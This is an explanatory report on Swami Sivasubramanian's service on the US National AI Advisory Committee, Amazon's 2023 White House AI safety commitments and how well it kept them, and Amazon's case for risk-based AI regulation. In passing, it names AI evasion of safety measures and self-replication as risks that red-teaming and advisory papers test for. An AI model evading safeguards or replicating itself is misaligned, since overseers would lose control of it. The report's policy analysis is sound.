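# Swami Sivasubramanian on the US National AI Advisory Committee, and Amazon's position on AI regulation

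## Who is Swami Sivasubramanian, and what did they do on the National AI Advisory Committee?

Swami Sivasubramanian is a vice president at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents computing power, data storage and AI models to other organisations. From May 2022 to May 2025 they sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts that Congress created to advise the US president on AI. During those three years OpenAI released ChatGPT, the White House collected voluntary safety promises from Amazon and six other companies, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, and President Trump revoked it. Sivasubramanian was therefore advising the government on AI while it was deciding what to ask of companies that sell the technology, including their employer.

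### Career at AWS

According to their biography in NAIAC's first annual report (2023), Sivasubramanian managed AWS's big-data services and its "NoSQL" databases, which don't use the fixed tables of older systems, before taking on machine learning. The biography also credits them with more than 250 patents.

Swami Sivasubramanian's author page on the AWS blog lists four services whose development they led: DynamoDB, a database; SageMaker, a set of tools for building and training machine-learning models; Amazon Q, an AI assistant for businesses and programmers; and Bedrock. Bedrock matters most for policy. AWS customers use it to access foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Some of these models are Amazon's own and others come from outside developers such as Anthropic, so AWS both makes and distributes foundation models.

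Sivasubramanian was vice president of database, analytics and machine learning when the government appointed them in April 2022, according to Amazon Science's *Swami Sivasubramanian named to National AI Advisory Committee*. They have since become Vice President for Agentic AI, which refers to systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They were still an AWS vice president in the first week of December 2026, when *In an era of times of great change* (Moore, 2026) covered their appearance at re:Invent, AWS's yearly conference.

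### The committee's powers and members

Congress provided for the committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which was one division of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2021. President Trump vetoed that bill on 23 December 2020, both houses of Congress overrode the veto, and it became law on 1 January 2021 without his signature. In its draft advice to the second Trump administration, NAIAC mistakenly wrote that Trump signed the act on 20 December 2019, which is the day he signed the previous year's defence act. Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations*, a news report of March 2025, also states incorrectly that he signed it, but gives no date.

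The statute gives the committee thirteen subjects to advise on. They include US competitiveness in AI, the state of the science (explicitly including progress towards artificial general intelligence), the workforce, government operations, international cooperation, and whether the government is dealing adequately with ethical, legal and safety issues. One item covers accountability and legal rights, including oversight of AI by "regulatory and nonregulatory approaches". Regulation was therefore a small part of the committee's wide remit.

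The committee can only give advice. It cannot write rules, spend public money or compel a company to do anything. Its reports go through the Secretary of Commerce to the president and to committees of Congress, and nobody has to act on them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency best known for measurement methods and technical standards, handles the committee's administration.

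The U.S. Department of Commerce called for nominations in September 2021 and received 487. In April 2022 it announced 27 appointees from universities, nonprofits, a trade union federation and companies including AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, NVIDIA and Anthropic. Members serve three-year terms without pay, and the commerce secretary may give them a second term. They are special government employees, part-time advisers who keep their outside jobs and follow federal ethics rules. One member, Zoë Baird, resigned in October 2022 to take a post in the Commerce Department. By May 2024 the membership list had 23 names, and that September the department announced four new appointees.

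Congress had asked for a first report within a year of the act, by January 2022, but the committee did not exist by then. It held its first meeting on 4 May 2022 and reported a year later.

Amazon Science published two statements that Sivasubramanian made on being appointed. In one, they looked forward to helping the United States lead in responsible AI, widen access to jobs and education, and protect civil rights. This is weak evidence of their own views, because the wording is borrowed from Alondra Nelson, then head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Nelson had said nearly the same thing in the Commerce Department's announcement, the main difference being "ethical" development instead of "responsible". The other statement sounds more like an Amazon executive. Sivasubramanian called AI "the most transformational technology of our generation", said that people were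 only scratching the surface of it, and closed with "It's still Day One!", an old Amazon slogan. Neither statement mentions regulation.

### What the committee recommended

In its first year the committee divided its work among five working groups, and each member joined two. Sivasubramanian joined International Cooperation and Leadership in Research and Development, but not Leadership in Trustworthy AI, which studied how to assess and govern AI systems.

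The resulting report, of May 2023, sets out 14 objectives and 24 actions under four themes.

| Theme | Objectives | Actions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | 5 | 10 | Trial NIST's risk framework in at least three agencies; put a senior official in charge of AI at every agency |
| Research and development | 3 | 3 | Fund research on how AI and society affect each other; set up an observatory to measure AI progress |
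| Workforce | 2 | 6 | Train civil servants in AI; change immigration policy to attract technical talent |
| International cooperation | 4 | 5 | Promote the NIST framework abroad; found a research institute with allied countries |

The first recommendation in the report concerns the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST had published in January 2023 at the direction of Congress. The framework is voluntary guidance on finding and reducing the risks of an AI system, from design through to use. It has four functions, in which an organisation decides who is accountable for AI risk ("govern"), establishes where a system will operate and whom it could affect ("map"), tests for the risks ("measure") and acts on the results ("manage"). NIST's criteria for a trustworthy system include accuracy, reliability, safety, security, transparency, privacy and the control of harmful bias. NIST wrote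 the framework for any country, industry or use, and organisations can prepare "profiles" that adapt it to a particular setting, such as hiring.

The committee wanted more people to use the framework. It asked for an executive order under which at least three agencies would try it and report their experience within a year. For private companies, the committee suggested training and sharing good practice, as well as stronger incentives through government purchasing policies and conditions on federal funding. In one version, agencies would check that their contractors had adopted the framework or something like it. The framework would have stayed legally voluntary, but companies that wanted federal contracts would have had good reason to use it.

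Most of the other actions deal with how the government itself is run. For most of its existence, the White House office that coordinated AI policy had three full-time-equivalent staff on loan from elsewhere, and it had lacked a director since August 2022. The committee asked for a director and at least six permanent staff. It also proposed a Chief Responsible AI Officer for the whole government and a council on emerging technology, which the vice president might lead. It asked for enough money to enforce existing civil rights law where AI is involved. The committee left the use of AI in criminal justice to a subcommittee. It put off detailed work on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) to its second and third years.

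The committee reorganised for that work at the start of its second year. In June 2023, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report* announced nine new areas of focus, including "AI Regulation and Executive Action" and the safety of generative AI. The committee began meeting almost monthly and publishing short papers as well as annual reports. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) summarises these papers.

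*Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI*, published in July 2023, is the committee's paper most directly about regulation. It is a short guide to the reasons a government might regulate AI, the main types of intervention, and the difficulties specific to the technology. It does not recommend any of those interventions, and NIST classes it as a "non-decisional" document.

In October 2023 the committee issued a statement on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Public debate about this risk had grown that year. The committee said the debate should not distract from harms AI was already causing or crowd out thought about its benefits, but it neither endorsed nor rejected the possibility itself. But a companion paper on future risks, published the same month, treated large dangers as serious, listing malicious use,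 the evasion of safety measures and the destabilisation of democracy.

Other papers from that autumn were more specific. The committee asked the government to pilot a system for developers, businesses and users to report harm from AI products after release. In December it recommended that the government set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST to advance the measurement and testing of AI systems. The administration had already announced the institute and later set it up.

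In its second-year report, the committee compared its earlier proposals with passages from Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required a Chief AI Officer at each agency and created a White House AI Council, after the committee had asked for senior AI officials at the agencies and a technology council. The order also took up the NIST framework and launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme to give researchers computing power and data. But the committee drew up this list itself, and a match does not show that its advice caused the decision. Some of the matches are also loose. The committee had proposed a council that would cover all emerging technology and treat civil rights, the economy and national security as equal concerns, while the White House council dealt only with AI. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

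The committee turned to AI safety as a subject in its own right in NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), published that May after two panels of outside experts. It reached three findings:

- AI safety covers more than technical failure. A system can work exactly as designed and still do harm through the way people use it, so its safety depends partly on the organisations and social setting around it.
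- The science was thin. By one count, safety work made up two per cent of AI research. Even red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, had no agreed best practice and no standard for disclosing results. The committee judged the evidence for catastrophic risks to be "for now, largely speculative".
- Testing needed to widen. One survey of methods had found that 86 per cent of evaluations of generative AI looked at what a system could do, and not at how people interacted with it or what it did to society.

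The committee drew two recommendations from these, neither of which would have imposed a duty on AI developers. It said the new AI Safety Institute should treat safety broadly, considering both near-term and long-term risks, and simple systems as well as the most advanced ones. It also said the government should fund much more research on how to measure risk.

The last major document of Sivasubramanian's term was advice to the incoming Trump administration. The committee voted for a draft on 28 January 2025, according to the law firm Akin Gump's briefing *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). The draft has ten focus areas, including the workforce, education, health, small business and law enforcement. The committee proposed a national campaign to teach the basics of AI, help for workers whom AI displaces, and a government-wide scheme for testing AI models, based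 on an existing programme for approving cloud services. It also asked for more money for NIST and the AI Safety Institute.

Much of this repeated earlier advice, but the committee now tied its proposals to executive orders from Trump's first term and presented governance as a way to support American competitiveness and business as well as protect rights. In March, Nextgov/FCW reported that the committee had voted on a final version, which would go first to NIST and the Commerce Secretary and then to the White House.

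### How much of this was Sivasubramanian's work?

Very little of the committee's work can be traced to Sivasubramanian. The committee presented its first report as the consensus of all its members, but added that it did not necessarily represent the complete opinion of each member or of their organisations. The report is therefore poor evidence of what Sivasubramanian thought about any one proposal, and even poorer evidence of what Amazon thought.

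Sivasubramanian was one of nine listed members of the working group whose remit covered the three research actions in the 2023 report, and one of ten in the group whose remit covered the five international actions. The international actions include a proposal that Congress give the joint research institute at least $60 million over five years. Sivasubramanian may well have contributed to the eight research and international actions. By April 2024 they had moved to a group called AI Futures, which covered AI for science, hardware, and ways of measuring AI's effects on society and the economy. As before, a different group handled safety and rights. The safety findings of May 2024 list six members of that group as contributors, and Sivasubramanian is not among them. A quorum of the committee approved the findings, so Sivasubramanian may not have voted for them.

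Ten of the committee's 26 members signed personal perspectives at the back of its first report. Jack Clark of Anthropic argued for better measurement of AI systems. Christina Montgomery of IBM recalled that IBM had advocated a risk-based approach to AI regulation, and four members jointly called for a firmer commitment to rights. Sivasubramanian did not sign one. Neither did fifteen others, including Manyika of Google and Llorens of Microsoft, so readers cannot infer from this whether they agreed with the report.

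The committee's two annual reports and its safety findings contain no remarks or recorded votes by Sivasubramanian. The annual reports name the outside experts who addressed the committee, but don't list individual members' attendance or votes. Minutes might show which meetings Sivasubramanian attended, what they said and how they voted, but *NAIAC*, NIST's list of the committee's archived documents from January 2025, doesn't include any. NIST asks people to request them by email.

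Members could not cite their membership when making public statements in a personal capacity unless they added a disclaimer that the views were their own and not those of the committee, NIST or the Commerce Department. What Sivasubramanian said about AI policy elsewhere during these years cannot be read as the committee's position, nor can the committee's reports be read as Sivasubramanian's own views.

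### The committee after May 2025

Sivasubramanian left the committee when their first term ended. The committee still exists, at least formally. The Commerce Department closed fourteen of its discretionary advisory bodies in February 2025, and four more committees lapsed that September, but NAIAC was established by statute. The department's *Federal Advisory Committees*, a list current in September 2026, does not mark it as terminated.

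Signs of activity are harder to find. *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, the committee's official page, listed no upcoming meetings when NIST last updated it in July 2026. The page no longer names the members, so anyone who wants their names has to ask by email. NIST is still looking for new members. In an undated call for nominations, it told candidates that they might have to advise on subjects in America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy of July 2025, including innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

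## What did Amazon promise at the White House in 2023, and has it kept those promises?

On 21 July 2023, Amazon and six other companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and public trust. Amazon has kept some of them in ways that anyone can check, such as watermarking the images its models generate. There is little public evidence that it has kept others, especially the commitment to protect its models from theft. The most detailed attempt to measure compliance found evidence that Amazon had done 20 of the 30 things it checked.

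### Who represented Amazon

According to the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the other companies were Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each sent a senior executive to the Roosevelt Room to hear President Biden announce the agreement. Adam Selipsky, then chief executive of AWS, attended for Amazon. Sivasubramanian is not on the White House attendance list, which Smith (2023) shared with other journalists in *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023*.

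At AWS's re:Invent conference that November, Sivasubramanian announced Titan Image Generator, an Amazon model that puts an invisible watermark on every image by default. AWS had added the watermark "to build on our commitments we made at the White House", Sivasubramanian said, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *AWS rolls out new Titan AI models for image and text generation* (2023). Sivasubramanian also told the Indian news agency IANS that Amazon was one of the few companies to have made commitments on building models safely, "especially the future models".

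The rest of that interview, in LatestLY's *AWS Generative AI Models Safe From Harmful and Bias Content* (2023), is a poor guide to what Sivasubramanian personally thinks, because several of the sentences attributed to them match Amazon's July press statement almost word for word. Sivasubramanian did not discuss in either place whether the promises should be binding.

### The eight commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full wording of the commitments. Outsiders can check some of them much more easily than others.

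1. Red-teaming. Companies must test major new models for misuse, using their own staff and independent experts. The tests must pay significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication, and bias. An outsider can look for named testers and published results, but can't easily judge how hard the testers tried.
2. Information sharing. Companies must join or set up a forum for safety standards, and work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Membership is usually public, while most of what members tell each other is not.
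3. Security of model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Companies must store unreleased weights securely, restrict access to staff who need it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. Checking this properly would take an audit inside the company.
4. Outside reports of flaws. Companies must offer bounties or prizes for finding weaknesses in their AI systems, or add those systems to an existing bug bounty programme. Anyone can read the programme's rules, and a researcher can submit a flaw to see what happens.
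5. Marking AI-generated content. Companies must develop watermarks or provenance data (a record of where a file came from) for realistic audio and images, along with a tool that detects their own output. This is the easiest promise to test, because an outsider can generate an image, edit it and run the detector. It does not cover text.
6. Public reporting. Companies must publish a report on each significant new model, covering its limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety evaluations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. An outsider can compare the published report with that list.
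7. Research on societal risks. Companies must give priority to research on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They also commit "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams and protecting children. Published research is visible, but the White House set no amount that would be enough.
8. Society's greatest challenges. Companies must support AI work on problems such as climate change and cancer, train students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology. Lists of such projects are easy to find. It is harder to tell which ones go beyond ordinary business.

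### Which models were covered?

The promises covered less than the list suggests, because commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A new model would have to be more powerful than those already released, and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) concluded that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models.

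The document Amazon signed left out its existing models, the Titan family, so Amazon did not have to bring in outside experts to red-team them or publish a full report on them. This mattered because most customers did not yet have access to Titan's text models. In October 2023 Amazon was still offering them to selected customers in a limited preview, and AWS put two versions, Lite and Express, on general sale on 29 November. The model-specific promises would have applied to either launch only if the model was more powerful than GPT-4, which is very hard to believe of Lite, a small model that AWS sold for cheap summarising and copywriting.

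It is less clear whether the fifth commitment covered Titan Image Generator, which was new that November. The commitment applied only to image models more powerful than DALL-E 2. If Amazon's model was more powerful, it needed a watermark. Otherwise, Amazon did more than it had promised by adding one.

The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the commitments would cover many later models as the technology improved. If it means the day a model comes out, they cover only models that surpass every rival's, and a company slightly behind the leaders might never have to do anything. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. That test would cover most serious upgrades,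 but Amazon had signed the July version.

Some promises had no such limit. Research on societal risks and training for workers, for example, don't depend on any particular model.

### Amazon's account of its promises

In its statement on the day, Amazon called the commitments "forward-looking" and "aligned with Amazon's approach to responsible and secure AI development". A week later Amazon described them as consistent with how it already built generative AI. Its July statement gave several examples:

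- AI Service Cards, documents that set out an AWS service's intended uses, limitations and design choices. AWS had launched them in 2022.
- CodeWhisperer, a programming assistant that scans code for security flaws and suggests fixes.
- Titan's filters, which reject inappropriate requests and block output such as hate speech.

These are real safeguards, but they cover only part of what Amazon agreed to. Service cards come close to the public reporting described in the sixth commitment. A scanner that finds flaws in a customer's code is useful, but it does not test whether a model could help someone attack a computer system. None of the examples involves biological weapons or self-replication. All of them existed before the agreement, so they aren't evidence that it changed anything at Amazon. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reports that a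 White House official told reporters some of the commitments would change what companies did, but Amazon did not identify any such change.

Amazon gave much more detail that October, when it answered the British government's questions ahead of the AI Safety Summit. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the company said it judged Titan by whether the model made harm more likely or more severe than it would be if a malicious person had only the internet. Amazon concluded that Titan added no safety risk on that measure, but it did not publish the results behind this conclusion.

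The British government had also asked when Amazon would consider it unsafe to continue developing or deploying a model. Amazon did not name a stopping point. It replied that measuring capabilities was an evolving science and that researchers still needed shared definitions and better ways to connect a capability with a risk.

In the same document, Amazon said it was "actively exploring" watermarks, which it introduced a month later. It was still preparing a service card for Titan, although it had cited service cards as an example of responsible practice in July. It was more specific about security, describing restricted access, monitoring for insider threats, and a rule that a second engineer had to inspect code before it could be checked in.

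### How well has Amazon complied?

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording, and searched each company's public documents up to 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately, and the whole team settled disagreements. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, which for Amazon was Nova, a newer family than Titan.

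The average score was 53 per cent. Amazon scored 66.7 per cent, level with Meta and behind OpenAI (83.3), Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

| Commitment | Amazon | Average | What the researchers did not find at Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 33% | 35% | External testing; tests for every listed risk |
| Information sharing | 75% | 53% | Sharing non-public information with government |
| Security of model weights | 33% | 23% | An insider-threat programme specific to Nova; access limited to staff who need it |
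| Outside reports of flaws | 50% | 34% | New bounties, contests or prizes |
| Marking AI-generated content | 100% | 92% | Nothing missing |
| Public reporting | 86% | 64% | Results of adversarial testing |
| Research on societal risks | 75% | 55% | Evidence of an empowered trust and safety team |
| Society's greatest challenges | 33% | 35% | Non-commercial research on major problems; help for citizens to understand AI |

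Some of Amazon's gaps were common across the industry. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for covering every red-teaming risk or for sharing information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. Amazon had cited its services for drug development and energy use as work on society's greatest challenges, but the researchers gave no credit for these because Amazon was selling them.

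A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may still have kept its promise. Only the sixth commitment requires companies to publish anything about their models, and a company has good reasons not to describe exactly how it guards its weights. The wording also left a lot to judgement, and the two scorers initially agreed on only 75.6 per cent of the scores.

A few of Amazon's individual scores are questionable:

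- The fourth commitment lets a company either create bounties or add AI to an existing programme. Wang and colleagues found that Amazon had done the latter, which should be enough, but they counted the two options as separate indicators and gave it half marks.
- They recorded no evidence of external red-teaming. Yet elsewhere in the same scorecard they note that Amazon reported using external red-teamers, without giving the results.
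- One score is generous. Amazon got a point for watermarking audio because Nova did not produce any at the time.

The paper also gives two different averages for weight security, 17 per cent in the abstract and 23 per cent in the table of scores. The difference comes from Palantir, which has a score of zero in one place and full marks in another. None of this changes the general picture, but small gaps between companies don't mean much. The scores also can't show whether the commitments had any effect, because Amazon might have taken the same steps without them.

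### What Amazon disclosed in 2025

Amazon has since published more about its testing. The G7's Hiroshima process has a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and companies can report on their practices by answering a standard set of questions. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), dated 4 November, covers its Nova models.

Much of it refers to Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, the company's policy for its most capable models. The framework sets "Critical Capability Thresholds", levels of ability at which a model could become seriously dangerous, in three areas:

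- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- automated AI research and development

Amazon tests for the most a model can do in these areas during training, before release, and before any major update that could make the model materially more capable. If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon says it will put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying it. This comes closer to answering the British question of 2023, although Amazon still sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them.

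The report also fills some gaps in the table. Amazon had two outside groups evaluate Nova Premier. Nemesys Insights assessed weapons risks, and METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, assessed automated AI research. Amazon also published a separate evaluation report on the model. Nova's image, video and speech models all add watermarks, so Amazon can now cite an audio watermark.

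Other answers are less informative. When asked whether it has an insider threat detection programme, Amazon refers readers to its framework without answering yes or no. It answers a question about whether it reports incidents publicly by describing a "structured approach" that balances transparency with security. Amazon wrote all of these answers itself, so the report is better evidence of what the company is willing to disclose than of how well its safeguards work.

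### Can anyone hold Amazon to its promises?

The commitments carry no penalties, and the White House did not create a way to monitor them. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, reported that the companies had agreed to some outside oversight without any detail on who would audit them or hold them accountable. James Steyer, who runs the nonprofit Common Sense Media, told the reporters that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge".

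David Evan Harris (2024), a former Meta research manager, gave the Senate an economic reason to doubt that companies will keep voluntary promises. In 2018 Facebook chose to show its users fewer viral videos, TikTok supplied them instead, and Facebook later went back to competing for the same audience. Harris called the White House commitments positive steps, but not enough. The comparison isn't exact, since Facebook acted alone and the AI companies made their promises together. But a joint promise only solves the problem if each company believes the others will keep it, and outsiders could not verify most of the White House commitments.

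The commitments' vague wording makes that worse. Wang and colleagues questioned whether promises as broad as "protecting children" mean much when nobody has defined success. They recommended specific goals, duties suited to each company's role, and regular public reports. Amazon, by contrast, praised the commitments as "flexible" practices that could change along with AI.

The Biden administration replied that it had never intended voluntary promises to be enough. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), delivered at the July event, Biden called them "real" and "concrete" but said that managing the risks would also take new laws, regulations and oversight. In September, the White House called them "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).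 This is a fair defence of asking for promises in 2023, when the alternative was to wait for Congress, but it became weaker in January 2025, when Trump revoked the executive order that had followed the promises.

The revocation did not cancel the commitments. The companies had said they intended to keep them in effect until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The White House did not say who would decide when that had happened, or whether state or foreign laws would count. As of December 2026, Amazon's commitments remain public promises that no regulator is responsible for enforcing. Amazon now seems to give them less prominence. Its November 2025 report mentions commitments it made at that year's Paris AI summit, but not the ones it made at the White House.

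## What does Amazon mean by risk-based regulation, and what has Sivasubramanian said about it?

Amazon wants governments to regulate the uses of AI that could seriously harm people, such as decisions about health or hiring, and to leave low-risk uses mostly alone. Its executives have explained this risk-based approach several times since early 2024, though not always consistently. Sivasubramanian has spoken publicly about responsible AI and about working with policymakers, but is not known to have endorsed risk-based regulation. The evidence for Amazon's position comes from the company and its other executives.

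### What makes regulation risk-based?

Under risk-based regulation, legal duties increase with the harm an AI system, or a particular use of it, could cause. The term is broad, and the disagreements are about the details. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all asked for risk-based rules at a Canadian parliamentary hearing in February 2024. The EU's AI Act is also risk-based, but AWS finds it too complicated.

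One question in risk-based regulation is who decides which uses count as high risk. A legislature can list them in the law, or leave the decision to each industry's regulators or to the companies.

Another question is whether the duties apply to a model or to a use of it. Duties on a model apply before anyone has chosen what to do with it, while duties on a use apply only when someone uses the model for something like medical diagnosis.

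Lawmakers also have to choose who carries the duties. At the Canadian hearing, Nicole Foster, who directs AWS's global AI policy, explained the usual division between developers, who make general-purpose AI systems or services available, and deployers, who put them to use (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence Number 109*, 2024).

### One model, two uses

Suppose two customers build on a language model that AWS offers through Bedrock. A music service uses the model to recommend songs, and an employer uses it to rank job applications and decide who gets an interview. A listener who gets a bad recommendation loses a few minutes, while a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job. If the model marks down older applicants, the employer may also be breaking discrimination law.

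Foster told the Canadian MPs that a definition of high risk should start with "a meaningful decision that may impact an individual's human rights or health and safety". Ranking job applicants meets that test, unlike recommending songs. Foster did not think that using AI to detect a face or blur the background in a video interview should count as high risk just because it happens during recruitment.

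The table applies her testimony to the two customers and compares it with a rule aimed at the model itself.

| | Songs, under Amazon's approach | Hiring, under Amazon's approach | Either use, under a rule aimed at the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Explain what the model is suitable for | The same | Assess the model's risks, document them and perhaps register the model |
| AWS, if it only hosts the model | Pass that information to customers | The same | Depends on whether the law treats a host as a developer |
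| Customer | Follow existing law | Test the system on its own data, assess the risks and perhaps pay for an outside audit | No new duty |

Some witnesses had proposed to MPs a federal registry of large generative models, with companies evaluating the risks of each model and giving the government a plan to reduce them. This proposal is close to the approach in the last column. Foster replied that a registry would not be an effective way to find out whether a system worked properly for a particular use, and that the only way to do so was to test it for that use.

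She is right about the hiring system. Whether it treats applicants fairly depends on the job, the applicants and the employer's instructions, none of which the developer knows in advance. Her argument is weaker for dangers that come with the model. If a model can help someone build a weapon, testing it on job applications won't reveal that. An employer also can't retrain a model that turns out to be biased. These are good reasons to have both kinds of rule, as the EU does. Its AI Act regulates high-risk uses, including recruitment, and separately puts duties on developers of general-purpose models.

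Whether the law regulates uses or models matters a great deal to a cloud provider. Foster said that more than 100,000 organisations were using AWS's AI and machine-learning services. If duties depend on the use, most of the work falls on the minority of those customers who do something risky. If they depend on the model, AWS has to do the work for every model it develops, even if nearly all its customers use them for low-risk tasks such as recommending songs. Foster's definition of a developer is also broad enough to cover AWS when it makes another company's model available, so AWS would benefit from keeping developers' duties light.

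Rules on uses can still cost AWS money. Foster said that some risk assessments cost millions of dollars, before any audit. A customer facing that bill might drop the project and buy less from AWS, so AWS has a commercial reason to want a short list of high-risk uses. Its argument could still be right, but this incentive is a reason to look closely at which uses AWS would classify as high-risk.

### What Amazon's executives have said

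In a policy post from early 2024, Amazon asked the United States to adopt "sectoral, risk-based approaches" to AI. Sectoral means that the regulators who already oversee an industry would also oversee the use of AI in it. Amazon wanted safeguards particularly where AI could affect people's health, safety or civil rights, and named Japan, the UK and Australia as countries with a similar approach. It also said it was already developing and deploying AI responsibly, and that regulation should require other companies to do the same.

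At an industry conference around the same time, David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel and head of global public policy, described a method for writing such rules. According to TechTarget's *Amazon weighs in on AI regulation*, Zapolsky wanted policymakers to name the use that worried them, ask "what's the bad thing you're trying to stop", and work backwards to rules and voluntary practices that would prevent it. He warned against regulating risks that don't exist yet, because that might block uses that could save lives.

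Foster's testimony on 7 February was the most detailed of these statements because she was responding to a specific bill, Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill would have put special duties on "high-impact" systems, and Foster thought the definition was too vague. It covered AI used by police officers, and she asked whether that would include autocorrect on a traffic ticket. She also objected to the bill's criminal penalties, which she said could have a chilling effect on innovation. But when an MP asked whether legislators could define high impact differently from companies, she said that this was "perfectly legitimate". The bill died in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued.

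Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, was much more sceptical in June 2025. "The tension with regulation of any kind is that it tends to retard progress," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Security Chief Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation* (2025). He preferred to let the industry, driven by its customers, work out the right standards.

### Do these statements fit together?

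Amazon's statements from 2024 mostly agree, as one would expect of a company line. Each singles out health, safety and people's rights, and opposes rules that treat all AI alike. When Amazon announced that it had joined NIST's AI safety consortium, it expressed support for "effective risk-based regulatory frameworks" in a sentence almost identical to one in Foster's testimony.

Amazon probably wants regulators to be responsible for whole industries but impose duties on only a few uses of AI within them. This would reconcile its request for sectoral rules with Foster's complaint about treating everything in recruitment as high risk.

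Taken literally, Schmidt's remark conflicts with the earlier positions. Someone can believe that regulation slows progress and is still sometimes worthwhile, but Schmidt was also talking about who should set standards. Foster had told MPs to rely on international standards bodies and wanted standards that a law could refer to, while Schmidt wanted the industry and its customers to settle them. In the hiring example, AWS's customer is the employer. The applicant, whose rights Amazon's 2024 position was supposed to protect, buys nothing from AWS and has no influence over its standards. Schmidt runs security, though, and a comment to a reporter is weak evidence that Amazon had changed its policy.

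Amazon doesn't object to all checks on models. It told the British government in 2023 that it used "risk-based approaches" to evaluate its own Titan models. Foster told the Canadian committee that AWS wanted the White House commitments "internationalized", according to openparliament.ca (2024), and several of those commitments concern the testing and security of models. Amazon has been much more comfortable with voluntary promises about models than with laws that impose duties on a model regardless of its use.

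### Europe, the states and the Trump administration

AWS's main complaint about the EU's AI Act is that companies can't understand it. Sasha Rubel, who works on AI policy for AWS in Europe, made this case at the re:Invent conference in December 2025, according to ITPro's *Responsibility and innovation are not opposites*. Rubel cited a study by the consultancy Strand Partners in which 68 per cent of EU organisations did not understand their obligations under the act. Companies that were unsure about compliance typically invested up to 30 per cent less in technology.

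AWS commissioned the study, and the investment figure doesn't show that the act caused the difference, because smaller or less technical companies might both invest less and understand the law less. The findings support Rubel's request for simpler rules and more agreement between countries, but they don't show that the act covers the wrong uses.

Rubel also compared AI regulation to the British law that limited early motor vehicles to two miles an hour in towns and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. That law restricted every vehicle, wherever it was going, so the comparison is a better argument against broad rules on models than against strict rules on hiring software. In April 2026 Rubel told AI Magazine's *The AI Interview* (2026) that AI development was "outpacing regulatory frameworks", which could be an argument for flexible rules or for making rules faster.

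Amazon has nevertheless signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code is meant to help developers meet their legal duties for these models under the AI Act.

In a 2024 post, Amazon called for US federal rules to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations". It did not say whether Congress should override state AI laws, although a patchwork is hard to avoid if states can keep passing their own. Job applicants would have one national set of protections if Congress passed rules on high-risk uses before blocking state laws, but if it blocked state laws first, they would have to rely on existing discrimination law until Congress agreed on something. Amazon's request for "robust and consistent policies" from the federal government supports passing the federal rules first.

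Amazon wrote that post during the Biden administration, which it praised for giving federal agencies the next steps on AI regulation. Amazon's sectoral approach was supposed to begin that way. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Schmidt's call for less regulation came less than five months later, and Bloomberg Law noted that officials at other large technology companies were saying similar things at the time.

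### What risk regulation leaves out

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the law professor Margot Kaminski argues that lawmakers who treat the harms of AI as risks adopt a set of assumptions, usually including that people will use the technology. They therefore try to fix it and give less thought to whether it should be used at all. Amazon's approach has this tendency. An employer would have to test its system for ranking job applicants, but nobody would have to ask whether software should rank them.

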